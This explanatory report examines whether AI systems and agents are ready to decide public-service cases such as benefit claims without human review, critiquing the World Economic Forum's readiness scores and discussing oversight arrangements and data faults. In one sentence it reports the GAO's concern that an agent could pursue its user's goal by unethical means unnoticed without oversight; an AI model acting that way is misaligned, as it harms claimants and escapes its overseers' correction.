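# When AI systems are ready to run public services without human supervision

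## What unsupervised operation means in a public service

Much of what a government does for people is decide individual cases, such as whether a household qualifies for help with its rent, whether a patient may have another month of tablets, or whether a visitor may stay longer. Computers have done part of this work for decades, mostly the arithmetic and record-keeping, while an official approved the result. A system operates unsupervised when it completes a case and the result takes effect before any person has looked at that case.

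Agencies have plain reasons for wanting unsupervised operation. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report by two advocacy groups on US public benefits, lists the goals agencies usually state, including lower programme costs, less administrative work and less fraud. It also lists harms that faulty systems have caused claimants, from ruined credit to worse health.

The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. A short program that raises every pension by the same percentage each April operates unsupervised, and so might an AI system that reads claimants' letters and replies to them. Trusting the program is very different from trusting the AI system, even though people use "AI" loosely enough to cover both.

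### Kinds of automation

Fixed-rule automation applies conditions that people wrote in advance and does not learn from data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which process claims for state benefits, as examples. When such platforms failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or a policy whose meaning changed when it was translated into software. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rule declines anyone who has been continuously out of work for more than six months. The rule does not mention sex, but it could exclude women on maternity leave.

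A statistical model gets its rule from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. Auditors can read those weights, but the workings of a deep neural network are opaque even to experts, so auditors have to test it on cases and study the results. Both kinds of model score a family by what happened to other families with similar records, and either can be right on average but wrong about a particular family.

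Generative models produce new text or images in response to a request. New York City used one to power MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, and it wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, this happened because the city relied on the general competence of an outside supplier's model without testing it enough against local law.

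An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and other software to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. Estonia's Bürokratt is becoming one. It started as a chatbot with hand-written rules, and its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's databases to answer a citizen's question. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

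France's data protection authority, CNIL, notes in *Agentic AI* (2026) that no definition of agents is universally accepted and that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found around ten in use. The OECD proposed its own in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026). It explains in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* that an "AI agent" is a system that acts on its surroundings with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that split up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods "with minimal human supervision", so low supervision is part of the term's meaning. *Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), adds that a person still sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step.

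The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that an agent could misread its user's goal or pursue it by unethical means, and that without enough oversight the mistake could go unnoticed. It added that many existing tests do not suit agents because they leave out how an agent interacts with the systems around it. The GAO also cited a study in which the best agent finished about 30 percent of software development tasks, but that figure is now out of date.

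METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse where nobody can check success automatically. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Public services include both kinds of work, such as adding up a claimant's income, which has a checkable answer, and judging whether a hardship is exceptional, which often has none.

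Even researchers confuse different types of AI system. Rystrøm and colleagues read 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 31% opened with one type of system and then studied another, while 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Evidence about one type does not carry over to another, so agents can't be judged by the good record of fixed-rule pension increases, nor those increases by a chatbot's false statements about tips.

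### Where a person can stand

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each result before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system as it runs and can step in, but does not approve each case. Later review means checking results after they take effect, through sampling, audit, complaint or appeal. There may also be no person involved at all, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls "human-out-of-the-loop" in its *Key terms*.

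The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives two examples. A doctor who confirms each tumour that software has marked on an X-ray is in the loop. A bank analyst who can reverse the software's blocks on suspicious payments is on the loop. The customer's payment has already failed by the time the analyst reverses a block. Unsupervised operation of an individual case is therefore compatible with having a human on the loop or reviewing the case later, and only approval beforehand rules it out.

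Australia's guidance on agentic AI, which DTA (2026) announced in June, requires agencies to keep a human in or on the loop. An agency could meet this requirement by having staff watch a system that settles thousands of cases before anyone opens a file, so it does not rule out unsupervised decisions. But the guidance, in DTA's *Introduction*, also calls for reasoning logs that a person can audit.

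The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses "partial automation" both for a summary that software prepares for an officer and for a final decision that software makes and an officer reviews. The term therefore doesn't indicate whether a person reviewed a decision before it took effect. The directive doesn't cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, so a government's list of automated decisions may omit some of the oldest unsupervised ones.

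A person can also be present without checking anything. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) regards a decision as automated in effect if the operator accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it. UK data protection law requires a review that is more than a "token gesture", according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026).

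### One housing-benefit claim

In this invented example, Rosa Hale, a retired tenant, asks an English council for help with her rent of £120 a week. The council is more automated than most real councils.

Hale fills in the online form on a Sunday night. Fixed-rule software confirms that no required box is empty and gives the claim a number. No official sees this step, and few people would want one to. Canada's guide treats this kind of check as clerical.

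A generative model then reads a photograph of a letter about Hale's private pension, which pays £200 every four weeks, and enters the amount. The council has set the system to pass a case to an officer when the letter is unclear or when the income on record conflicts with the income declared. The EDPS recommends this kind of handover for welfare claims but warns against assuming that it will happen, since an automated system often cannot assess its own limits. An officer reviews the cases that the system flags, and the document check runs unsupervised for the rest.

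At the eligibility step, the council lets software accept claims but sends every refusal to an officer. Fixed-rule software then works out the amount. In a simplified version of the rules, the council pays the full rent minus 65% of any income above a set allowance. Hale's rent is £120 a week and Hale's income is £40 a week above the allowance, so the award is £120 − 0.65 × £40 = £94 a week.

But suppose the model reads the £200 as a weekly pension payment. Hale's income then looks £150 a week higher than it is. The deduction comes to 0.65 × £190 = £123.50, which is more than the whole rent, so the award falls to nothing. The council treats a nil award as a refusal, so an officer opens the file and may notice the mistake. If the model reads the £200 as a quarterly payment instead, Hale's income looks lower than it is and the award comes out at £116.50. No officer sees the case, because the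 software is granting the claim. In both cases the calculation is correct and the error comes from an earlier step, but the council's safeguard can catch that error only when it leads to a refusal.

Payment goes out overnight. A finance officer is on the loop, watching the totals and able to stop the run if they jump. The officer would notice a sudden rise across ten thousand accounts, but not an extra £22.50 for Hale. A year later, a routine comparison with pension records reveals the overpayment, which has reached £1,170, and the council asks for it back. Hale appeals, and a person reads the letter for the first time, twelve months after the model processed it.

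Real councils already mix these arrangements, with less AI. In response to a request for information about its benefits system, Dover District Council said it updates accounts using some of the data files it receives from central government. It said it considers this automation and tells customers so. It also uses central government's analytical data to select housing-benefit cases for review. It reported no fraud detection, risk scoring or other AI of the kinds listed in the request in its own system.

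### What is at stake in the decision

A favourable decision grants what the person asked for, while an adverse one refuses it, reduces or recovers a benefit, or imposes a penalty. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, treats the two differently in its software. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that approves eligibility in the most routine applications to extend a visit and sends the rest to officers. An officer still does the security checks and makes the final decision. None of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal, according to its *Question Period Note*.

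A wrong approval mostly harms the state, whereas a wrong refusal harms a person who may lack the means to fight it. But approvals and refusals are harder to separate than this suggests. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* covers a study in which automated sorting shapes the outcome long before an officer signs a refusal. An officer who knows the software has already removed the easy approvals may read the remaining files with more suspicion. Favourable decisions can also turn adverse later, as Hale's did. And where supply is fixed, as with council flats, granting one application leaves another applicant on the list.

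Reversibility is a separate matter. Before Canadian departments automate an administrative decision, they must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that sorts projects into four impact levels, partly by how long the decision's effects last and whether they can be undone. In Australia's standard, DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions as one way to keep oversight effective.

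Overturning a decision does not always undo its harm. A council can overturn a wrong refusal after three months and pay the arrears, but the tenant may have lost the flat by then. Later review is a fair substitute for prior approval only when it comes in time to prevent or repair the harm. Granting a request is not always safer than refusing it. A renewed prescription gives the patient what they asked for, but the wrong drug can do lasting damage before anyone audits the renewal.

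### Three questions inside "readiness"

People who call a public function ready for unsupervised AI may mean any of three things, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for all three.

They may mean that the function is suitable. Clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition all make a task easier to automate. The World Economic Forum's readiness scores, which subtract a function's complexity from its potential, mainly measure suitability. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to avoid using one if it is not. Better software does not settle that question, because a community might want a person to decide whether a family keeps its children even if a model made fewer mistakes.

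They may mean that the system is reliable enough, which somebody has to measure on the actual work. Few such measurements exist for agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,304 papers on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to test AI systems. They looked for benchmarks that used realistic public-sector tasks, covered whole processes, and reported cost and fairness. None met all their criteria. Agents may still be reliable at benefits work, but an official cannot look up whether they are. METR's week-long tasks don't fill this gap because none of them involves a housing-benefit claim.

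Or they may mean that the institution can answer for the result, which requires somebody who can explain a decision, correct it and take responsibility for it. Australia's standard requires agencies to assign accountability to a human even where AI agents decide autonomously across several steps. It also bars agencies from going beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data is fit for the planned level of autonomy (DTA, *Data*).

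A council could pass on the first two counts and fail on this one. Its housing-benefit formula suits automation, and its software may apply the formula without error. But suppose the records sit in a legacy system, one that is out of support or can no longer be updated, and nobody can retrieve the pension letter or the figure the model took from it. When Hale appeals, the council can repeat the amount it wants back but cannot show where that amount came from.

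## How experts have scored which government functions are ready

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) ranks 70 government functions by how ready they are for AI agents. It rates half of them as medium or high. The Forum, which brings together governments and large companies, produced the ranking with the consulting company Capgemini and a government technology centre in Berlin. The ranking comes from expert judgement, with little operating experience to check it against. Capgemini acknowledges in *GovTech* that governments have not yet applied agentic AI at scale.

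### From nine judgements to one score

A function, in this framework, is a recurring piece of work that leads to a clear result, whichever department does it. For example, housing, health and education departments all assess eligibility, which includes gathering information, checking credentials, applying the criteria and recording the decision. The authors drew up the list after consulting officials and specialists in several countries. They included only work that governments everywhere do regularly and that either affects citizens substantially, fulfils a legal duty or makes other functions possible.

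Experts then scored each function from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. Three of these measure potential:

- whether software can do the work or it needs human judgement
- whether it needs an agent, or simpler automation would do
- whether it is frequent or important enough to justify the investment

The other six measure complexity, so a high score on them counts against the function. Three cover implementation challenges: the state of the data, the difficulty of connecting to existing systems, and the likely resistance from staff. The remaining three cover risk and ethical impact: whether automation could introduce bias or harm, how severe and reversible an error would be, and how sensitive the information is.

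The formulas are simple averages and one subtraction:

- Potential = the sum of its three criteria ÷ 3
- Implementation challenges = the sum of their three criteria ÷ 3
- Risk and ethical impact = the sum of its three criteria ÷ 3
- Complexity = (implementation challenges + risk and ethical impact) ÷ 2
- Readiness = potential − complexity

The result can range from −3 to +3. A score above 1.5 means high readiness, and the authors consider these functions suitable for early deployment with robust safeguards. A score from 1.0 to 1.5 means medium readiness, for which they recommend a phased introduction after more preparation. A score below 1.0 means low readiness, for which they advise governments to monitor, test and prepare for the longer term. Ten functions scored high, 25 medium and 35 low.

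Three functions from the published table show how this works.

| Function | Potential | Implementation challenges | Risk and ethical impact | Complexity | Readiness | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity monitoring | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 2.17 | High |
| Benefit calculation and distribution | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 1.50 | Medium |
| Eligibility assessment and verification | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 3.17 | −0.17 | Low |

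Cybersecurity monitoring ranks first because it has the highest possible score for potential and the lowest possible score for implementation challenges, even though its risk score is above the middle of the scale. Benefit calculation is just as complex overall but has less potential. Its score of exactly 1.5 falls just short of the high range, which starts above 1.5. Eligibility assessment has a risk score of 3.67, which means it got the worst score on two of the three risk criteria and a 3 on the other.

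A housing-benefit claim like Rosa Hale's passes through functions in all three areas. Document validation scores high (1.67), working out the award scores medium, and deciding eligibility scores low. Hale's trouble began in document validation, the function with the best score, when the software misread a pension letter. The framework scores each function separately and does not count the damage a mistake in one can do in the next.

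In *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Kelly Ommundsen, who leads the Forum's digital inclusion work, also introduces the framework with a housing-benefit claim. In this imagined example, a citizen applies at nine on a Sunday evening, and by Monday morning three agencies have assessed and approved the claim without any employee logging in. But the example depends on eligibility assessment and on orchestrating a service across agencies, which the framework's scorers put in the low area, at −0.17 and −0.33.

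### Who gave the scores

The paper describes the scorers as experts in agentic AI and public-sector operations, but does not name them or say how many there were. Practitioners and other specialists reviewed the results and reconciled differences. Outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the judgements, because the published table gives three averages for each function without the nine scores behind them.

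The named contributors include four people from Capgemini and staff of the Forum and the Berlin centre. The authors also thank 17 experts for interviews and consultations. Seven of these experts work for technology or consulting companies: two for HCLSoftware and one each for Capgemini, HP, Salesforce, Scale AI and ServiceNow. Most of the others come from governments, the World Bank and a university.

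Some of these companies have a direct commercial interest in the scores. Capgemini promotes agents to governments in *Gen AI and agentic AI across government PoV* (2025). Collins (2026), who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, makes the case for agents on the Forum's website in *The new era of public sector service is about building trust*. The scores may still be right, and the scorers put half of the functions in the low area. But without the scorers' names or individual scores, outsiders can't tell how much the sellers' optimism affected the result.

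### Are half of government functions ready?

Only ten functions, or 14%, are in the high area. The other 25 in the "ready" half are medium, and the authors consider these less likely to bring major change soon. In a Capgemini press release, WindPress' *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Ommundsen described nearly half of the functions as "both high-impact and achievable in the near term", but the table supports that for at most the ten in the high area.

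The 50% figure also depends on how the framework treats scores that fall exactly on a cutoff. Eight functions score exactly 1.00, among them revenue collection, identity verification and the first processing of applications. They count as medium because the medium area includes scores of exactly 1.0, whereas the high area requires a score above 1.5. If the medium area had required a score above 1.0, only 27 of the 70 functions (39%) would have qualified.

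One point on one complexity criterion changes the readiness score by a sixth. Scoring each of those eight functions one point more harshly would therefore have put them all in the low area. Another seven functions score 0.83, so one more lenient point for each would have moved them into the medium area and raised the share to 60%. People choosing whole numbers from 1 to 4 to describe the typical government worldwide could easily differ by a point, so the headline share could as well have been about 40% or 60%.

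According to the paper, the thresholds reflect expert consensus and the areas have no sharp boundaries. Such thresholds are reasonable for mapping priorities, but they are harder to defend when the headline finding is a count of the functions on one side of a boundary.

The text of the report also disagrees with its table in three places:

- The text includes data quality assurance among the prominent functions of the high area. In the table it scores exactly 1.00, the lowest score that still counts as medium.
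- The text uses eligibility determination to illustrate medium readiness, with high potential and medium complexity. In the table eligibility assessment has a complexity of 3.17 out of 4 and ranks 61st.
- The text puts two-thirds of the 15 public-service functions in the high area. The table puts three there. Two-thirds is correct only for the high and medium areas together.

The table is the safer guide, because its rankings follow from the published formulas.

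Most of the ten highest-scoring functions involve watching, collecting or organising information, such as monitoring computer systems, managing appointments and preparing public reports. Only one, preparing and awarding tenders, plainly involves deciding between outside parties. Functions that settle a person's or an organisation's case often score much lower, with grant and subsidy allocation at −0.67 and investigation at −0.50. An exception is "authorization, licence issuance and suspension", at 1.33, but that single score covers both granting a licence and suspending one, which could close a business.

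### Adding conditions up, or requiring each one

The formula adds up the scores on its criteria, so a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. This would still be true with stricter thresholds.

Data quality has a limited effect on readiness because it is one of three criteria in one half of the complexity score, which makes it a sixth of complexity. Benefit calculation has an implementation average of 1.33, so its three implementation scores add up to 4 and its data score must be 1 or 2. Replacing that data score with a 4, the worst possible, would lower readiness by at most half a point, from 1.5 to 1.0, and the function would stay in the medium area. A government with very poor income records would therefore get the same broad advice as one with excellent records. The same half-point drop would take cybersecurity monitoring from 2.17 to 1.67, which is still high.

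The alternative is to treat each condition as a requirement, so that meeting one does not make up for failing another. Some conditions for unsupervised operation are requirements in this sense. If the data is unusable, or the law gives the software no authority to decide, a function is not ready to run without supervision, even if it has a high volume of cases and willing staff.

Adding up scores makes more sense while people are checking the work. An officer who looks at every case can correct a misread pension figure, so poor data mainly slows the agency down. Without the officer, the same data leads to wrong payments. A total score that is useful for choosing a first project can therefore mislead a government deciding whether to stop checking.

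Fewer functions count as ready if implementation challenges and risk must each score below 2.5, the middle of the scale. Eight of the 35 "ready" functions fail this mild requirement, including fraud detection, payment processing and cybersecurity monitoring. If a function must also score above 1.0, 22 of the 70 remain, or 31%. These cut-offs are no more scientific than the Forum's, but they show how much the headline figure depends on letting a function's strengths offset its weaknesses.

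The authors write that high potential does not offset high complexity, but it does when one number is subtracted from the other. Revenue collection has a complexity of 2.33 and counts as medium because its potential is 3.33. Analysis of legal and regulatory frameworks is less complex, at 1.67, but counts as low because its potential is only 2.33.

The weights make the offsetting stronger, because each potential criterion counts for a third of a point and each complexity criterion for a sixth. One extra point for volume and impact therefore cancels two extra points for the severity of errors. High volume is also a danger in a system that nobody checks, because the same mistake reaches more people before anyone notices it.

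### What the framework assumes about supervision

The framework assumes that people will supervise the agents, with a human in the loop for key decisions, or at least on the loop. It recommends "bounded autonomy", which means that an agent has a defined scope, passes some cases to people and makes its decisions transparent. Capgemini's *Why is agentic AI the focus of our latest GovTech collaboration?* also calls human oversight integral to responsible deployment. A high readiness score is therefore advice to start using supervised agents in that function, not a finding that they can run it without supervision.

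None of the nine criteria covers how often a system makes mistakes. The error criterion measures only how bad a mistake would be. Expected harm depends on both, so a function where each mistake does modest harm can still do a lot of damage if the system gets one case in five wrong. The framework's four public-sector case studies report figures such as hours saved or the share of enquiries handled, but no error rates.

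Under another criterion, a function loses up to a full point if simpler automation would do the job as well as an agent. Raising every pension by the same percentage would score badly here because it needs no agent, yet it is among the easiest public tasks to leave to unsupervised software. The framework measures how worthwhile an agent would be, so a task can lose points even if it is safe to automate.

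A readiness score also doesn't show how much freedom a government should give the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, and defines five levels. An agent that drafts a benefit award for an officer and one that pays the award overnight may use the same model and perform the same function, so the Forum's table has one score for both.

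The authors' reply to many objections of this kind is that the scores are global starting points. They ask each government to go through six steps:

1. Assess local conditions, including data, legal clarity and public trust.
2. Plan how to reduce the risks.
3. Score the functions again with local knowledge.
4. Start with the high-readiness functions.
5. Run small pilots with real users and real data.
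6. Repeat the assessment as conditions change.

A function with a low global score might suit a country that has good shared databases, while a high-scoring one might be unachievable where old systems are hard to replace. The authors see identifying such differences as the purpose of the exercise.

Rescoring locally answers the complaint that no single number can fit both Estonia and a country with paper files. Pilots could also supply the error rates that the scores lack, if someone measures them. But rescoring changes only the formula's inputs, not the formula itself. A council that honestly gave its own data the worst score would still find benefit calculation in the medium area. The local factors have no minimum levels, and legal clarity about accountability is only one of nine. The paper calls explainability and auditability "non-negotiable", but neither is among the criteria that produce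 the score.

### Counting routine tasks

Two years earlier, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, took a different approach. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) split government services into tasks and counted how many were routine, instead of asking experts for an overall judgement about each function.

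The researchers began with 377 services that UK central government provides online, which handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of those are checks by people and machines on whether a vehicle is taxed. The researchers set aside services that only give information, along with some they could not classify. That left 201 services that involve a decision, with about 143 million transactions a year.

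For each service, at least one researcher read the web page and guidance, followed the application process and worked out what officials would have to do. The researchers matched this work to an international list of 193 occupational tasks, such as verifying information or filing documents. A service's score is the share of its tasks that are routine, meaning repetitive and governed by rules. Following earlier work in labour economics, they called a service highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. Of the 201 services, 149 qualified, and these handled 84% of the transactions. Saving one minute on each transaction would free about 1,200 working years annually.

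This method is easier to inspect than the Forum's, and the researchers had no stake in selling agents. But it has the same weakness in how it combines scores. The researchers gave every task equal weight because they had no data on how long each one takes. Suppose a service has eight tasks, six of them filing and checking, and the other two judging whether evidence is credible and deciding the claim. It would score 75% and count as highly automatable, although software may be unable to do the part that matters most to the applicant.

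By a stricter count from their table, only 66 services, or 33%, consist entirely of routine tasks. The share falls less when measured by transactions, because the busiest services tend to be the simplest. The 70 services with at least 90% routine tasks handle about 69% of transactions.

The Forum's scorers put benefit calculation near the top of the medium area, while Straub and colleagues found benefits to be among the least automatable topics, alongside childcare and national security. These results are compatible because Straub and colleagues scored whole services, including the eligibility judgements that the Forum scored separately and also rated low. Both analyses suggest that calculating a benefit is much better suited to automation than deciding who qualifies.

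Straub and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their estimate. They worked from public web pages without help from the officials who run the services. They left out local government and the health service, and they counted new claims but not the maintenance of existing ones. They also had no measure of how much of the routine work software already did, so some of the 84% may already be automated.

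The estimate is also from March 2024, before agents could do much. The researchers knew that generative AI was weakening the link between "routine" and "automatable", so they looked separately at 20 of the less routine services. They judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 and high potential in one, but did not distinguish between helping officials and replacing them. Today's models can do far more non-routine work, so a new count would probably be higher. It still would not show which work software can do unchecked, because the method does not account for the consequences of errors. Straub and colleagues did not propose using the method to decide that. They wrote that they do not believe AI can directly replace the staff concerned, and they hoped automation would leave those staff more time for judgement.

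### A vision of agents with humans on the loop

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) begins by describing what government could look like with AI agents throughout, then considers what would have to be true for that to happen. Luukas Ilves, the lead author, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. The first version, from May 2025, covers ten layers of government, from service delivery to procurement, but scores none of them. Ilves and his colleagues say they are relatively optimistic about the technology's reliability and leave AI safety, ethics and forecasts to other work.

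*The Agentic State* isn't an independent check on the Forum's framework. Manuel Kilian, who heads the Berlin centre, contributed to both, and the Forum's report thanks Ilves and recommends the paper as further reading. GovInsider's *Agentic state vision requires an ecosystem-wide approach to data innovation and stewardship* describes the Forum's list of 70 workflows as the Berlin centre's second white paper.

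*The Agentic State* goes further on autonomy than either scoring exercise. It proposes that agents handle routine benefit claims from start to finish, including the decision, and explain each result in plain language. Agents would pass only the most complex or novel cases to people. Civil servants would set the targets, manage exceptions and oversee high-value decisions. In this report's terms, agents would decide most claims unsupervised, with a human on the loop.

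The proposed target for those claims is an accuracy above 97%, which is an illustrative goal and not a measurement of any system. At exactly 97%, a system would wrongly decide 3,000 of every 100,000 claims, and the target does not distinguish between overpaying someone and wrongly refusing them. Whether 97% is good enough also depends on how accurate officials are at the same work, and the paper gives no figure for that.

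Ilves and colleagues disagree with the Forum about data, at least in emphasis. The Forum counts poor data as a barrier. Ilves and colleagues argue that agents can interpret scanned documents, handwritten notes and inconsistent databases, which reduces the need to clean up the records first. Their argument has some merit, since older software could not read messy letters, but agents may still misread them. Elsewhere in the same paper, they ask for much more order, including standard identifiers for people and places and a complete audit trail showing where each piece of data came from.

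The first version leaves the conditions for letting agents decide mostly as open questions. The authors ask how confident an agent should be before it acts alone, and when its output becomes a legitimate public act. They suggest that agencies might need a kind of power of attorney to pass an official's authority to the software in a defined way. They also suggest reversing the usual burden of proof in some areas, so that an agency might have to justify insisting on human review, because review costs money and may add little. And they ask whether the "right to a human" should be absolute, or whether someone who wants a person to decide might have to wait longer.

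An expanded version followed in October 2025, with twelve layers and more than 20 contributors. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* (2025), it calls for tamper-resistant audit trails, structured explanations of agents' decisions and clear routes for passing cases to people. *Vision Paper*, a short summary of the same version, adds that the legal framework would tie each agent's actions to an authorised official and that citizens could appeal. ComplexDiscovery also reports that experts at the launch workshop recommended starting with limited deployments and expanding them based on evidence and citizens' feedback.

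## What data unsupervised decisions need, and what governments have

Software that decides a case alone relies entirely on the records, so if a record is wrong, it will reach a wrong decision even when it works perfectly. Yet data quality makes up only a sixth of the complexity part of the World Economic Forum's readiness scores.

### How a wrong record becomes a wrong decision

Suppose a benefits agency tops up low earnings and takes its earnings figures from the tax authority's database.

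The record may be out of date. For example, if a claimant loses a job on the 3rd of the month but the employer only reports pay at the end of the month, the software still finds a salary and refuses the claim. An automatic check for impossible values does not catch the error, because the figure was true until recently and is in the right format.

The agency may have attached somebody else's record to a person's file. Where two databases share no identity number, software often matches people by name and date of birth, so two women called Maria Santos who were born on the same day look like one person. One of them can then lose a benefit because of the other's salary.

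A field can also mean different things in two agencies. A tax authority may use "income" for income before tax, while a benefit agency uses it for income after tax. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a related mistake by treating a year's income as if people had earned it evenly across the year.

A missing record can turn into a zero, because many programs replace blanks with zeros so that a sum will run. If an employer has not yet reported a claimant's wages, the claimant appears to earn nothing and the agency overpays. In a pension system, a blank year in someone's contribution history counts as a year without contributions, and the pension is too low for life.

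Fixed-rule software will apply its rule to a faulty record unless someone foresaw the fault and wrote a check for it. A statistical model can also learn the fault from its training data. For example, if officials used to reject incomplete applications, and homeless applicants often had no address on file, a model trained on those decisions may treat a missing address as a sign of a weak claim.

Small error rates add up when a decision needs several records. If a decision needs ten records, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. About one decision in ten would then rest on at least one wrong record, even though each database's owner could truthfully report 99% accuracy.

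### One fault in a million claims

Suppose the agency decides a million claims a year, and the software attaches a stranger's earnings record to 3% of them, or 30,000 claims. In 10,000 of these, the mix-up does no harm because the stranger earns about the same as the claimant. Another 12,000 claimants get too little, or nothing, because the stranger earns more, and 8,000 get too much because the stranger earns less. Those 20,000 wrong decisions would be two-thirds of the errors that the 97% accuracy target in *The Agentic State* allows, even if the software made no mistakes of its own.

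Caseworkers make mistakes too, and a team that misread 3% of a million files would also get 30,000 wrong. But those mistakes would have many causes and would mostly affect different people each time. The matching fault has a single cause, so if the agency recalculates awards every month, the software will use the same wrong records and pay the same 20,000 people the wrong amount. The fault is also more likely to affect people who have common surnames, changed their name when they married, or have a name that officials spell in several ways. Its one advantage is that correcting the matching rule can fix thousands of cases at once, which is impossible with scattered human errors.

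A caseworker with the file open would notice some mismatches, such as a payslip that names a bakery in Leeds when the tax record names a bank in Bristol. The caseworker might also notice a blank if the missing figure was on a letter in the file. Out-of-date records are harder to catch because the caseworker often sees the same old figure on the screen. Differences in definition are probably the hardest, since every number looks plausible and the caseworker may share the misunderstanding. An agency that stops checking cases therefore loses a safeguard against mismatches and blanks, but much less protection against differences in definition.

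Later review finds the fault only if the reviewer checks records from outside the system. A random sample of 500 claims would contain about 15 mismatches. A reviewer who compares each claim with the claimant's payslips should find most of them, but one who reruns the calculation on the stored earnings figure will find none. Monitoring total spending helps even less, because overpayments and underpayments partly cancel out.

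### The UK's guidelines for AI-ready data

The UK Government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (January 2026) group the requirements under four pillars. They adapt a framework from the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes good data practice.

| Pillar | What a dataset needs | Obstacles that public bodies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Technical optimisation | Formats and connections that software can use, the right level of detail for the task, and fast enough access | The NHS has more than 50 systems for managing contacts and 190 authorisation services. The environment department, DEFRA, has more than 500 paper-form services |
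| Data and metadata quality | A plan for measuring and fixing errors, and a description of what the data means, where it comes from and how often it changes | Inconsistent data structures make it hard for the Department for Work and Pensions to expand its use of AI |
| Organisation and infrastructure | Named people responsible for quality, access and incidents, and staff who understand the data | Data owners often lack the authority to enforce standards |
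| Legal, security and ethical compliance | A lawful basis for each use, privacy assessments, access controls, and notes on known biases | Public bodies interpret data protection law in different ways |

Some of the worst delays were mostly organisational. A team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) needed more than a year to align several departments' privacy notices before it could use AI to analyse responses to public consultations. Esynergy, a consultancy that works with the public sector, told the interviewers that "accountability without authority fails". It also said that the default answer to a proposal could be no when senior managers had not stated how much risk they would accept.

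Officials based the guidelines on thin but useful evidence from seven interviews and the work of 12 organisations. Technology providers reviewed the first draft, and the acknowledgements include Amazon's cloud business AWS, Microsoft and Databricks, which all sell data platforms. One recommendation, for a storage design called a "lakehouse", cites Microsoft's documentation. The suppliers' involvement is a reason to be cautious about the recommended products, but less so about the reported obstacles, because departments had little reason to exaggerate them.

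A self-assessment checklist covers three of the four faults in the benefits example. Teams use it to check whether they know how often the data changes, what each field means, and whether stable identity numbers exist or are "explicitly missing". It has no question about how software should treat a blank field. The UK Government says datasets do not need to be complete, as long as the data they contain is correct. That is reasonable advice for training a model, which can learn from part of the population, but poor advice for calculating a pension from a record with a year missing.

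For AI agents, the guidelines recommend the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and tools. The owner of a database sets up a server that describes the data in a form software can read, and an agent requests the records it needs. The National Archives, which keeps the government's official records, warned that agents and bots can cause sudden surges in demand, and the guidelines suggest limiting how often software can make requests.

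The protocol makes it easier for an agent to get a record but doesn't correct errors in it. Easier connections may encourage developers to have agents consult more databases for each case, which would make small error rates add up, as they did with the ten records. Global Government Forum's *OECD warns ‘institutional incoherence’ is undermining members’ digital ambitions* (2026) reports that the OECD wants further foundations for agents, including clear records of automated actions and points where the user can review, challenge or override the system's actions. In the benefits example, such a record would show Maria Santos whose salary the agent had used.

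The guidelines list six things to measure (accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, validity and uniqueness) but set no numerical threshold for any of them. They give examples of how up to date data should be for detecting fraud, reporting and strategic planning, but not for deciding an individual's claim.

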